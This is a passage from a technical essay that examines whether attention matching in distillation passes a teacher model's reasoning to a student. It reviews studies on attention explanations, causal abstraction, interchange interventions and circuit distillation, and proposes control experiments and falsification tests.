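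The simulation scores are weak evidence that the students learned something specific to the teacher. A student that always gave the correct verdict would agree with the teacher on about 93.5% of reviews. The best attention-trained student in the table agreed on 96.6%, so it must have repeated the teacher's mistakes on at least 3.1% of reviews, which is nearly half of the reviews the teacher got wrong. The corresponding student without highlights must have done so on at least 1.4% of all reviews. These are only lower bounds, and two models may make the same mistake just because a review is confusing. Reporting agreement separately for the reviews the teacher got wrong would provide better evidence.

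Pruthi and colleagues also measured how much the teacher depended on the highlighted words by removing them from its input. Removing the words chosen by attention lowered the teacher's output by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.04 for random words. This directly supports premise 1 for this classifier. Removing LIME's words lowered the output slightly more, by 0.32, though Pruthi and colleagues point out that the test favours LIME, which relies on similarly damaged texts. LIME was still one of the least useful methods for teaching students, so words can matter to a teacher without being the best ones to teach from.

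The highlights that helped student models also didn't help people. Thirty crowdworkers each read 40 reviews with highlights, then guessed the teacher's predictions on 20 reviews without them. Those who had seen attention highlights were right 69% of the time, compared with 68% for LIME and 75% for random highlights. The differences were not statistically significant, so this small study doesn't show that random highlights are better. But it doesn't support the idea that an explanation useful to a student model must also be useful to a reader.

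### Choosing the attention that teaches best

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, went a step further and adjusted the explanation until it taught the student as well as possible. For each token, their method averages the raw attention scores it receives in head $h$, which gives $s_h$. It then combines the heads with weights $\lambda_h$:

$$e=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_h \lambda_h s_h\Big)$$

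Training alternates between two steps. First, the student learns to match the teacher's predictions and this explanation. Then the method adjusts the head weights so that the student would match the teacher's predictions better on other examples, where it sees no explanations. The teacher itself doesn't change.

The researchers tested the method on film reviews, small photographs and translation quality estimation. The first two columns show the percentage agreement between student and teacher, and the last shows the correlation between their estimates of translation quality.

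| Explanation in training | 1,000 reviews | 4,500 photographs | 4,200 translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.44 | 84.02 | 0.772 |
| Size of gradient | 82.98 | 83.98 | 0.854 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.79 | 83.44 | 0.709 |
| Attention, average of all heads | 85.72 | 84.81 | 0.819 |
| Attention, last layer only | 83.15 | 84.65 | 0.772 |
| Attention, optimised head weights | 92.56 | 85.42 | 0.863 |

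The film-review gain is hard to dismiss. The student trained on optimised attention reached 91.48% with 500 reviews, while a student trained without explanations reached 84.84% with 2,000. The optimised attention also matched people's highlights better than the plain average of heads did. The method uses extra examples of the teacher's predictions to set the head weights, but the review teacher has only 48 heads, so those weights can't hold much information.

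The comparison between attention and gradients is less even. Every student in these experiments produced its explanations from its own attention, even when the target came from the teacher's gradients, so the teacher's attention may have been easier to match. The format of the explanation also made a large difference on the translation task. Training on the teacher's averaged attention gave a correlation of 0.819 when the function that set the head weights could switch heads off completely, but 0.735 when it kept every head on, which is lower than the correlation with no explanation.

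Optimising for student performance also favours heads that help the student, whether or not the teacher relies on them. A head could get a large weight because it marks useful words, even if removing it left the teacher's answers unchanged. Fernandes and colleagues themselves advise caution about judging explanations by this measure alone.

### Gains from irrelevant targets

Work on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture, shows that higher accuracy can be very poor evidence that attention carried reasons. These models often learn to guess answers from the wording of questions. If the answer to most training questions about sports is "tennis", a model can do well without using the picture. Researchers therefore use a test set, VQA-CP, in which the common answers differ from those in training.

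Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this test by 8 to 10 points. Both train a model to make its answers more sensitive, as measured by gradients, to the parts of a picture that people consider relevant. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong parts. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

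| Parts of the picture used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, chosen once | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, chosen afresh in each pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

All the versions gained about the same amount and largely answered the same questions correctly. Their accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss had made the models less likely to give the answers that were common in training, which helps only when different answers are common in the test. On an ordinary dataset, where the same answers are common in both, training on relevant parts of the picture lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Shrestha and colleagues then built a penalty that doesn't depend on the picture and pushes the score of every answer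 towards zero. With the penalty applied to just 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP.

Relevant cues slightly changed which parts of the picture the models depended on, but this change was not visible in their accuracy. With these cues, the part of the picture that most affected a correct answer was among the three most relevant parts for 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. Both figures were higher than with irrelevant or random cues.

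*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) replies that poor cues may hide real benefits. In one dataset, the usual way of matching cues to objects marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by meaning found only 2.6. If "relevant" cues are often irrelevant, comparing them with irrelevant ones will understate what good cues could do. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but a better student still doesn't show that the attention carried reasons, because random cues had produced the same gains.

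Regularisation, meaning any pressure that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, won't explain every improvement. For example, LeaF's random masking did not reproduce the gains from its chosen deletions. But a student can improve without learning what its teacher responds to. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) found that adding noise to the inputs during distillation produced better students. It also measured how each model's predictions shifted when the inputs changed slightly. The correlation between the student's shifts and the teacher's was at most about 0.03, with or without noise in training.

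### Reasons with the words out of order

A written explanation seems a more promising carrier of reasons than attention weights. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, had a 7-billion-parameter teacher write out the reasoning for each answer in three sets of multiple-choice questions. They trained small students to produce this text either before or after the answer. The accuracies for GPT-2, in percent, were:

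| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.11 | 60.20 | 59.05 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 67.20 | 69.71 | 66.27 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 70.92 | 70.26 | 71.04 |
| Answer, then shuffled reasoning | 69.56 | 70.15 | 70.56 |
| Answer, then 15 key words, shuffled | 71.24 | 74.99 | 71.47 |
| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 63.81 | 60.02 | 59.90 |

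Students that gave their answer before the reasoning did best, even though they could not use the reasoning to reach the answer. Shuffling the words of the reasoning reduced their performance only slightly. For example, one question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster, and the teacher's reasoning is that bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds. Once the words are shuffled, the text no longer indicates who is stronger. Training on it can still lead the student to associate bodybuilders, strength and throwing, which may be enough to answer correctly.

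The content mattered, since words that merely resembled the answer gave almost no gain. Wadhwa and colleagues used integrated gradients to pick the 15 key words. On QuaRel, they also asked people to pick up to 15 important words, and those words raised GPT-2's accuracy to only 67.06%. The teacher's text helped the student, but not because the student followed its argument.

Shuffled reasoning placed before the answer lowered accuracy sharply, to 34.56% for GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA. This drop may not show that these students needed coherent reasoning. Another student, Gemma 2B, scored only 20.52% on QuaRel, where each question has two options and guessing would give 50%, presumably because it often failed to produce a usable answer after generating scrambled text.

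In larger models, too, distillation can raise accuracy without improving the causal structure of the model's reasoning. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) found this when it compared models distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text with an instruction-tuned model.

Attention matching could work much like the list of key words. If the teacher attends strongly to "not" and "waste", training the student to match those weights may teach it that both words matter without teaching it that "not" reverses the meaning of "waste".

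### Maps that contain the answer

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports some of the largest gains. A teacher reads a sentence and its reference translation, and an explanation method produces a map of how strongly each source token bears on each token of the translation. The student, which has to translate the sentence, combines this map with its own attention scores. Unlike the students of Pruthi and colleagues, it also receives a map at test time.

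The study measures translation quality by BLEU, which scores the overlap between a translation and the reference from 0 to 100. Maps made from the teacher's attention raised the score from 25.8 to 45.8 for German to English. For French, with a larger teacher, the best method was value zeroing, which raised the score from 27.1 to 63.0. Value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the vectors at other positions change.

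These maps can reveal the answer to the student. The German sentence "Er ist gestorben" could become "He died" or "He passed away". If each word is one token, the map has two columns for the first translation and three for the second, so the student can infer which one to produce from the map's size alone. The pattern within the columns can reveal more. The researchers make the same point when they describe the maps as an "auxiliary 'memory'" from which the student can reconstruct the target.

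The gains also fit this account because they came from adding the maps to the encoder, the part of the student that reads the source sentence. If the maps worked by showing which source word to translate next, they should help most in cross-attention, where the words of the translation attend to the source. But adding attention maps there lowered the German score to between 15.7 and 25.6. The researchers suspect that the student's translation drifts away from the reference, so the fixed map no longer fits. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't remove the leak in the encoder.

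The researchers also gave students random maps, which lowered the German score to 23.0, and nearly diagonal ones, which lowered it to 21.6. These results don't establish the researchers' conclusion that the useful maps contain meaningful alignments between the languages, because the random maps lacked both the alignments and the information about the reference. In another experiment, the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translation, and attention maps raised the score from 54.6 to 75.4. The teacher had again computed each map from the translation the student had to produce.

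The ranking of methods may partly reflect how easily a transformer can imitate each kind of map. The researchers trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the maps and checked whether it found the three most important source tokens for each word. Across methods, its success correlated with the student's BLEU score at 0.88 to 0.97. Attention maps could therefore rank well because another transformer can easily reproduce them, even if they explain the teacher poorly.

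Students trained by ordinary attention matching receive no attention targets at test time, so they avoid the worst form of this problem. But the answer can still affect training. The teacher in Arib and colleagues' work is given a verified solution, and its attention to the student's attempt may mark where the attempt departs from that solution. This could explain some of the gains from attention self-distillation. Teaching this way is legitimate, but it differs from passing on how the teacher would solve the problem without the solution.

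### Controls for an attention gain

An improvement from attention matching counts as evidence about reasons only if students with less informative targets improve less. The most useful replacements for the teacher's attention, with everything else in training unchanged, are these:

| Replacement target | What it preserves | What an equal gain would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's weights, shuffled among the tokens | How concentrated the weights are | It didn't matter which tokens received the weight |
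| Equal weights on all tokens | The pressure of an extra loss term | A general restraint on attention was enough |
| Weights from an equally accurate teacher that makes different mistakes | Attention to words relevant to the task | The gain wasn't specific to the first teacher's way of answering |
| The same teacher's weights when it has a different problem in view | The teacher and the student's text | The gain didn't depend on understanding this problem |

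If the trainer reshuffles the targets in every pass, each of $n$ tokens receives an average target of $1/n$. Under the usual KL loss, the student then does best by giving all tokens equal weight, so this becomes a noisy version of the equal-weights control. Shuffling once per text keeps the targets uneven but makes the student memorise arbitrary patterns. Attention sinks also complicate shuffling. Moving a sink's weight onto ordinary words could damage the student for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the text, while leaving it in place may make the real and shuffled targets almost identical. If the sink has 80% of the weight, for example, shuffling the other tokens can change only the remaining 20%. Saha Roy therefore measured how far the control targets differed from the real ones before training on them, and found median divergences of 0.53 to 1.42 nats.

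Comparison with a second teacher is the best check on whether the attention conveys one model's reasons. Suppose teachers A and B are equally accurate but disagree on some reviews. Two students learn to predict A's verdicts, one trained with A's attention and the other with B's. If A's attention reveals how A decides, the first student should predict A's verdicts more accurately on the reviews where the teachers disagree. If both students do equally well on those reviews, the attention probably only helped them find useful words.

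*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) shows how to build the last control in the table. The researchers keep the student's response fixed but give the teacher a different problem, along with that problem's reference solution if the teacher normally sees one. They repeat this with three pairings of problems to analyse how a student's predictions change. The same mismatched teacher could also supply attention targets for training.

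All the students also need the same texts, the same number of training steps and several random seeds. The trainer should choose the strength of the loss separately for each target, since a setting that suits real attention may be too strong for shuffled attention. Extra computation needs its own control. When Wadhwa and colleagues replaced the reasoning before the answer with meaningless filler tokens, GPT-2 still improved, though never as much as it did with the real reasoning.

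A final comparison should use data that differ from the training data, such as restaurant reviews for a student trained on film reviews. Such a test is not enough by itself, because VQA-CP was one and models trained with random cues passed it. The control students should take the test too, and researchers should also report accuracy on the training data and on an ordinary test set, as Shrestha and colleagues recommend. A student that had learned good reasons for its answers should outperform the controls on the new data without becoming less accurate on the old data.

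## Intervention tests of a shared mechanism

Good controls can show whether the content of the teacher's attention helped the student during training, but not how the student uses that attention afterwards, which is the subject of premise 3. The two-token counterexample shows that the premise is false as a general rule, but it could still be true of a particular student. To establish that, researchers would have to change corresponding parts of the two models in the same way and check that their outputs change similarly.

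### Copying an activation into another run

The theory of causal abstraction makes this kind of comparison precise. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a neural network if every intermediate quantity in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and changing that part affects the network just as changing the quantity affects the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

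$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i))=\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The function $\omega$ translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state must give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. One quantity in the algorithm may correspond to several neurons. In one of the paper's examples, the algorithm records whether two inputs are equal, and the network represents this by whether two neurons have equal activations.

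The usual test is an interchange intervention, which is another name for activation patching. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates it with a network that always adds three numbers correctly. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum in a hidden unit called L3, and then adds the third number. The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on a source input, such as 4, 5, 6, and record the activation of L3. If the hypothesis is right, this activation represents 9.
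2. Run the network on a base input, such as 1, 3, 5, but replace the activation of L3 with the recorded one.
3. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, which is 9 + 5 = 14.

Without the swap, the output would be 9. An output of 14 after the swap is evidence that L3 stores the sum of the first two numbers, whereas 15 would suggest that it stores the sum of all three. One swap cannot distinguish every hypothesis, because the output would be 12 if L3 stored only the first number (4 + 3 + 5) and also if it stored the sum of the last two (1 + 11). Changing the source to 4, 5, 7 distinguishes these two, since the output would still be 12 if L3 stored only the first number but 13 if it stored the sum of the last two.

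Researchers therefore repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score poorly on this measure, in which case it solves the task in a different way from the algorithm.

To compare a student with its teacher, researchers can use the teacher in place of the algorithm. They choose a part of each model, make the same swap in both with the same source and base texts, and compare the two outputs. They don't need to know which algorithm the teacher uses. Activations stay within their own model, so the teacher's vectors can be longer than the student's.

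### Training a student on swaps

*Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) turned this comparison into a training objective. After each swap, the student learns to give the output that its teacher gives after the corresponding swap. The method is adapted from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which trains a network to give the output that a chosen algorithm predicts after each swap.

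In their illustration, the source is "The water ___ solid" and the base is "I ate some ___". Each model processes the base, but with some of its hidden vectors for the second word replaced by those from the source. The teacher then fills the blank with "pizza" and the student with "salad". Training moves the student's prediction towards the teacher's, although neither word is right or wrong for this artificial mixture.

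For a student part $N$ and the teacher part $\Pi(N)$ paired with it, the loss is

$$L_{\text{swap}}=\sum_{x_1,x_2}\mathrm{CE}\big(S_{N\leftarrow x_1}(x_2),\;T_{\Pi(N)\leftarrow x_1}(x_2)\big)$$

$S_{N\leftarrow x_1}(x_2)$ is the student's output on the base $x_2$ when $N$ is set to its activation on the source $x_1$, and the $T$ term is the teacher's equivalent. CE is the cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount the student cannot change. Each training step swaps the vectors at 30% of the positions in one randomly chosen layer. Wu and colleagues add this loss, with equal weight, to three standard losses for predicting hidden words, matching the teacher's outputs, and matching its last-layer vectors.

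The teacher was the 12-layer BERT. The students had six or three layers, and their starting weights were copied from some of the teacher's layers. The table compares standard distillation with the version that swaps activations in all the student's layers. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts hidden words, so lower is better. The other scores have a maximum of 100.

| Measure | Six layers, standard | Six layers, with swaps | Three layers, standard | Three layers, with swaps |
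|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15.69 | 13.59 | 29.51 | 24.85 |
| Language understanding (GLUE) | 75.80 | 76.67 | 67.42 | 69.36 |
| Finding names in text (F1) | 92.12 | 92.35 | 88.89 | 89.67 |
| Answering questions (F1) | 79.99 | 81.33 | 68.38 | 70.50 |

A variant that also compared the last-layer vectors after each swap raised the six-layer student's GLUE score to 77.14. Wu and colleagues report this as a 1.77% gain, which is relative and equals 1.34 points.

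The loss targets the right property, because a student that minimized it for every pair of texts would respond to these swaps exactly as its teacher does. But the published results are all task scores, which have the same weakness as the gains from attention matching. A direct test would measure how often student and teacher agree after swaps on new texts, with and without the swap loss. A control with deliberately mismatched layers would also help, since the choice of layers barely affected the six-layer student's GLUE score, which was 76.71 with only a middle layer, 76.80 with only late layers and 76.67 with all layers.

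Even perfect agreement on these swaps would be weak evidence that the two models use attention in the same way. Each swap replaces the whole vector at a position, including everything that earlier heads and feed-forward networks have added to it. Two models could therefore respond alike even if they divide the computation differently among their heads.

### Aligning heads that do the same job

*Circuit Distillation*, by Somin Wadhwa, Silvio Amir and Byron Wallace, works with individual attention heads and then tests whether the mechanism has transferred to the student. The teacher is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the students have one or three billion parameters. In the main task, a model reads which object is in which box, such as keys in Box C and a phone in Box A, and must then complete a sentence about the contents of Box C with "keys". In a second task, the model must say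 what a character in a story believes, when that character may not have seen what happened.

Earlier research had traced how Llama models solve the box task. The researchers followed the same procedure to find the teacher's circuit, a small set of attention heads. When they replaced every other head's output with its average, the circuit answered 81% of the box questions correctly, compared with 85% for the whole teacher. A random set of heads of the same size answered 2% correctly.

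The next problem is to decide which student head corresponds to which teacher head. The researchers remove one head at a time, again by substituting its average output, and record the accuracy that remains. Let $P_S$ be the intact student's accuracy, $P_S^{-h}$ its accuracy without head $h$, and $P_T^{-g}$ the teacher's accuracy without head $g$. Each student head goes with the teacher head that minimises

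$$d(h,g)=\big|(P_S-P_S^{-h})-(P_S-P_T^{-g})\big|$$

Both brackets start from the student's accuracy, $P_S$, which cancels and leaves a distance of $|P_T^{-g}-P_S^{-h}|$. The rule therefore pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models equally accurate, even if one model loses much more accuracy than the other. Suppose removing a head lowers the student's accuracy from 0.68 to 0.60. The best match is a teacher head whose removal lowers the teacher's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.60, a loss about three times as large. Even if the losses were equal, the two heads could do different jobs, since accuracy is a single number. The researchers describe the pairing as heuristic.

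Training then makes the outputs of paired heads more alike. For a batch of prompts, the table $K_S$ contains the dot product of the student head's outputs for every pair of prompts, and $K_T$ contains the same for the teacher head. The loss compares these tables with CKA, the similarity measure that ignores rotations and changes of scale:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_SHK_TH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_SHK_SH)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_THK_TH)}},\qquad L=L_{\text{answers}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{pairs}}(1-\mathrm{CKA})$$

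Here $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, $H$ removes averages, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the teacher's head gives similar outputs for two prompts about keys and a different output for a prompt about a phone, the student's head has to show the same pattern, but its vectors can otherwise be quite different from the teacher's. Training changes only the circuit heads, which are 11 to 15% of the student's heads.

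The control keeps this loss but pairs the heads at random. Another comparison aligns whole layers at the same relative depth. The table shows the accuracy of the full student model. The teachers scored 0.85 on boxes and 0.76 on beliefs.

| Training | Boxes, 1B | Boxes, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Answers only, whole model | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
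| Answers only, circuit heads | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Answers and whole layers | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Answers and matched heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Random pairing left every student worse than before training, which rules out the idea that any extra pressure on the heads would have helped. That was a problem with several earlier results on attention and visual cues. The whole-layer version is a harder test, because random pairing damages the student and is therefore easy to beat. Matched heads beat the whole-layer version by 0.02 to 0.05, though the smallest gap, for the larger student on beliefs, was not statistically significant. The significance tests compare individual trained students on the same questions, so they don't measure how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs.

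### Did the mechanism move?

Higher accuracy is consistent with a transferred mechanism but doesn't establish one, as the researchers acknowledge. They therefore made three further checks on the one-billion-parameter student, using box prompts that it had not seen in training:

| Check | Before training | After training on answers | After circuit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of paired heads' outputs (CKA) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
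| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of causal scores with the teacher's | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The rise in output similarity is the least surprising result, because the loss rewards it directly. It still shows that the alignment extends to new prompts. The alignment is also specific to the chosen pairs, since the similarity between the same student heads and other heads in the teacher's circuit stayed between 0.30 and 0.35.

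The change in attention is more interesting because the loss contains no attention weights. In the teacher, certain heads attend from the end of the prompt to the object in the relevant box. After training aligned the outputs of the student's heads with the teacher's, the student's heads also attended more to the correct object. Attention matching does the reverse, aligning the attention weights in the hope that the rest of the computation will follow. However, the researchers measured the change in attention for only three pairs of heads, which they chose because they were among the most important in both models.

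Causal scores provide the best evidence. To score a head, the researchers replaced its output with its output on an altered prompt, with different objects and box labels, and measured how much less likely the right word became. They did this for 34 pairs of teacher and student heads. After circuit distillation, the student heads that mattered most tended to be paired with the teacher heads that mattered most. The correlation was moderate, at 0.55, and the estimate is uncertain. If the pairs were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.75, which only just includes the 0.27 for training on answers alone. The correlation before training was 0.18, which suggests that the pairing rule had matched the heads' causal roles rather poorly.

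The same check also gave a less favourable result. Before training, all of the student's 20 most important heads belonged to its circuit. After training to match the teacher's attention, 18 did, compared with 16 after training on answers alone, so both kinds of training moved some of the work to heads outside the circuit. The check also covered only the heads that fetch the object at the end, not the earlier ones that find the right box. The results therefore support a partial transfer of one stage of the mechanism.

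Wallace also co-wrote "Attention is not Explanation", and this later work does not contradict it. Attention is one of three checks, and the claim that the student's heads play the teacher's causal roles depends on the interventions.

### Backup heads and competing explanations

Backup heads can hide the effect of removing a head, as they partly did in GPT-2 small. This is a bigger problem when comparing a teacher with a student, because Haskins and Adams found that students rely more heavily on single components than their teachers do. Removing a head from a teacher with several backups could therefore have little effect, while removing the matching head from the student has a large one, even if both heads do the same job. Researchers can reduce the problem by removing related heads together, or by holding later heads at their original outputs so that they cannot compensate. Backups are more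 likely to hide a shared mechanism than to create the appearance of one.

Several incompatible mechanisms may fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to examine every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each allowed an average of 535.8 readings of its neurons as logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might be. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, in a total of 159 placements. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000.

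These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show that it does. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once allowed fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it.

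A more direct reply for premise 3 is that researchers can test whether teacher and student respond alike to the same interventions without a unique description of what either model does. Multiple possible descriptions are still a problem if researchers try many ways of pairing the models' components and report the best one, because some pairing may fit by chance. They can guard against this by choosing the pairs on one set of texts and testing them on another.

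### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

The swaps described so far directly replace a neuron, a head's output or a whole vector. Networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons, so researchers also use alignment maps, which are invertible functions that rewrite a hidden vector in new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and then convert the result back to the original coordinates. They usually train the map to maximize interchange intervention accuracy.

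Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative if the map can be any invertible function, because under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves the task. The key assumption is that different inputs always lead to different hidden vectors. A flexible enough map can then carry out the algorithm itself, by using those vectors to identify the inputs and sending each swapped combination to a vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

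This also happens in practice. The researchers used sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which the model has to supply the right name. With a flexible map, language models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, although they cannot do the task.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In a 410-million-parameter model, linear maps became more successful during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map succeeded from the start. Another reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. The flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names missing from its training data. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that which maps to allow is best explored together with generalisation and prediction.

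*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that linear maps are not safe either. Suppose a hidden vector has two coordinates. The first is −3 if the subject is "man" and 3 if it is "woman", but nothing later in the model uses it. The second determines the verb, which is "is" if the coordinate is negative and "are" if it is positive. This coordinate is −1 for both "the man" and "the woman", so the base, "the man", has the vector (−3, −1) and the source, "the woman", has (3, −1). With a linear map, an intervention can replace the sum of the base's coordinates with the source's sum while preserving the base's difference. The base vector becomes (0, 2), and the model continues "the man" with "are".

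The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, but in this model it doesn't. The researchers found such spurious features in trained language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm's behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a model.

Researchers can test a student without trained maps by swapping whole heads or layers within each model, using pairs fixed in advance. The agreement then can't come from a trained map. Both causal distillation and the causal scores in *Circuit Distillation* have this advantage. However, such swaps are coarse and may move several kinds of information at once.

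### When nobody knows the circuit

Circuit distillation needs access to the teacher's internals, a known circuit for the task, and a student that can already do the task to some extent. Researchers have traced circuits for only a few narrow tasks, so the need for a known circuit rules out most of what people want small models to do.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models work the same way without first describing how either works. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task. They then check whether a variant's hidden vectors, allowing for linear transformations, are more similar to its own original's than to the other model's. If not, they count the two models as sharing an interpretation. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, models from the GPT-2 and Pythia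 families scored an average of 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

The method is only a partial solution, because Sun and Toneva still have to know which components lie outside the circuit before they can alter them. Another option is to compute a causal score for every head in both models instead of searching for a circuit. This takes little compute for small models, about 35 minutes per student on one graphics processor in *Circuit Distillation*. The student's heads must still be paired with the teacher's, but some forms of attention matching already do this, because their loss assigns each student head to a particular teacher head.

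### Four tests for an attention-matched student

Suppose a student has learned to match its teacher's attention on film reviews, and its developers claim that it depends on the same words in the same way as the teacher does. Four tests could refute this claim. Each should use reviews from outside the training data and include a control student trained only on the teacher's outputs, since such a student may already partly resemble the teacher.

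Refuting the claim of a shared mechanism requires a clear effect in one model that is absent or different in the other. If an intervention has no measurable effect in either, the claim is unestablished rather than refuted. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) makes this distinction and also shows why an apparent success needs a control. The study gave models a misleading hint about the answer to a question and tested whether the hint also influenced the computation behind their later explanations. In one model, altering the internal direction that represented the hint had a large effect. But a direction produced by the same procedure from scrambled hint labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect, so most of it did not depend on what the hint was.

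Token replacement comes first because it takes the least work and needs no access to the models' internals. The researcher replaces "waste" with a neutral word that fits the sentence, records how much each model's output changes, and repeats this for many words with high and low attention. If the replacement changes the teacher's verdict but not the student's, the two models don't depend on the same words. If the control student's output changes match the teacher's as closely as the attention-matched student's do, the models may share a dependence, but attention matching did not produce it.

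A student that passes might still get its information about "waste" by a different route. Attention knockout tests this by preventing the matched heads from attending to that word. The claim fails if the block changes the teacher's verdict but barely changes the student's. If it changes neither verdict, although replacing the word changed both, the heatmaps don't show a route that either model depends on, which also counts against premise 1. Softmax gives the blocked weight to other tokens, and this shift alone can disturb a model, so the researcher should also block a different token with a similar weight. If training matched only the average over a layer's heads, the test must block all the heads in that layer.

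Knockout shows that a head uses information from the position of "waste", but not what that information is. Value patching tests this by keeping the attention weights from the original review and replacing the value vector at that position with one from a version that has "triumph" there. This test would distinguish the student from the teacher in the two-token counterexample. If a new word at $a$ changed the teacher's value there from 1 to −1, the teacher's output would fall from 0.95 to −0.85, while the student's would stay at 0.95 because its value at $a$ is always zero. For the film reviews, the claim fails if the patch makes the teacher's verdict more positive but leaves the student's unchanged or makes it more negative.

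As a control, the researcher can copy the value from a different review that also contains "waste", which should have much less effect. The researcher can also do the reverse, copying the attention weights and keeping the original values. Haskins and Adams patched these two paths separately to find what particular heads contribute. A student's vectors may be larger or smaller than its teacher's, so it is best to express each effect as a share of the effect of replacing the word itself in the same model.

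The first three tests might succeed only on the few words and heads chosen for examination, so the last test computes a causal score for every matched head over many reviews and correlates the student's scores with the teacher's. The claim fails if this correlation is no higher than the control student's, or no higher than it would be with heads paired at random. The researcher should first estimate the highest correlation to expect by splitting the reviews in half and correlating the teacher's scores on the two halves. If that correlation is only 0.6, a student whose scores correlate with the teacher's at 0.55 is close to the highest level expected.

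The researcher then repeats the comparison on restaurant reviews, and on film reviews with unusual wording such as "not a waste of time". If the correlation is high on ordinary film reviews but falls to the control student's level on these texts, that would refute any claim that extends beyond the training domain. The teacher may rely on different heads for restaurant reviews than for film reviews. If it does, a student with the same mechanism should shift to the corresponding heads, and a student whose scores did not change would fail the test.

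## From dependence on tokens to reasoning in steps

A student may depend on the same tokens as its teacher, by the same routes, and still not be reasoning. Premise 4 is that this dependence is reasoning and that a person can see it in the attention weights. An arithmetic problem shows the difference between dependence and reasoning. Priya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7 pencils. How many does she have left?

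One model multiplies 3 by 12 to get 36, subtracts 7 and answers 29. Another model saw this problem in training and recalls 29 whenever 3, 12 and 7 appear in a question about pencils. Both models need all three numbers, so their heatmaps could be identical, and blanking out any one of them would probably make both answers wrong.

The two models differ when 12 becomes 13. The first gets 39, subtracts 7 and answers 32, while the second has no answer to recall and may repeat 29 or guess. But changing the numbers doesn't expose every shortcut. A third model might always multiply the first two numbers and subtract the last. It would also answer 32, but it would still subtract if Priya found 7 pencils instead of giving them away.

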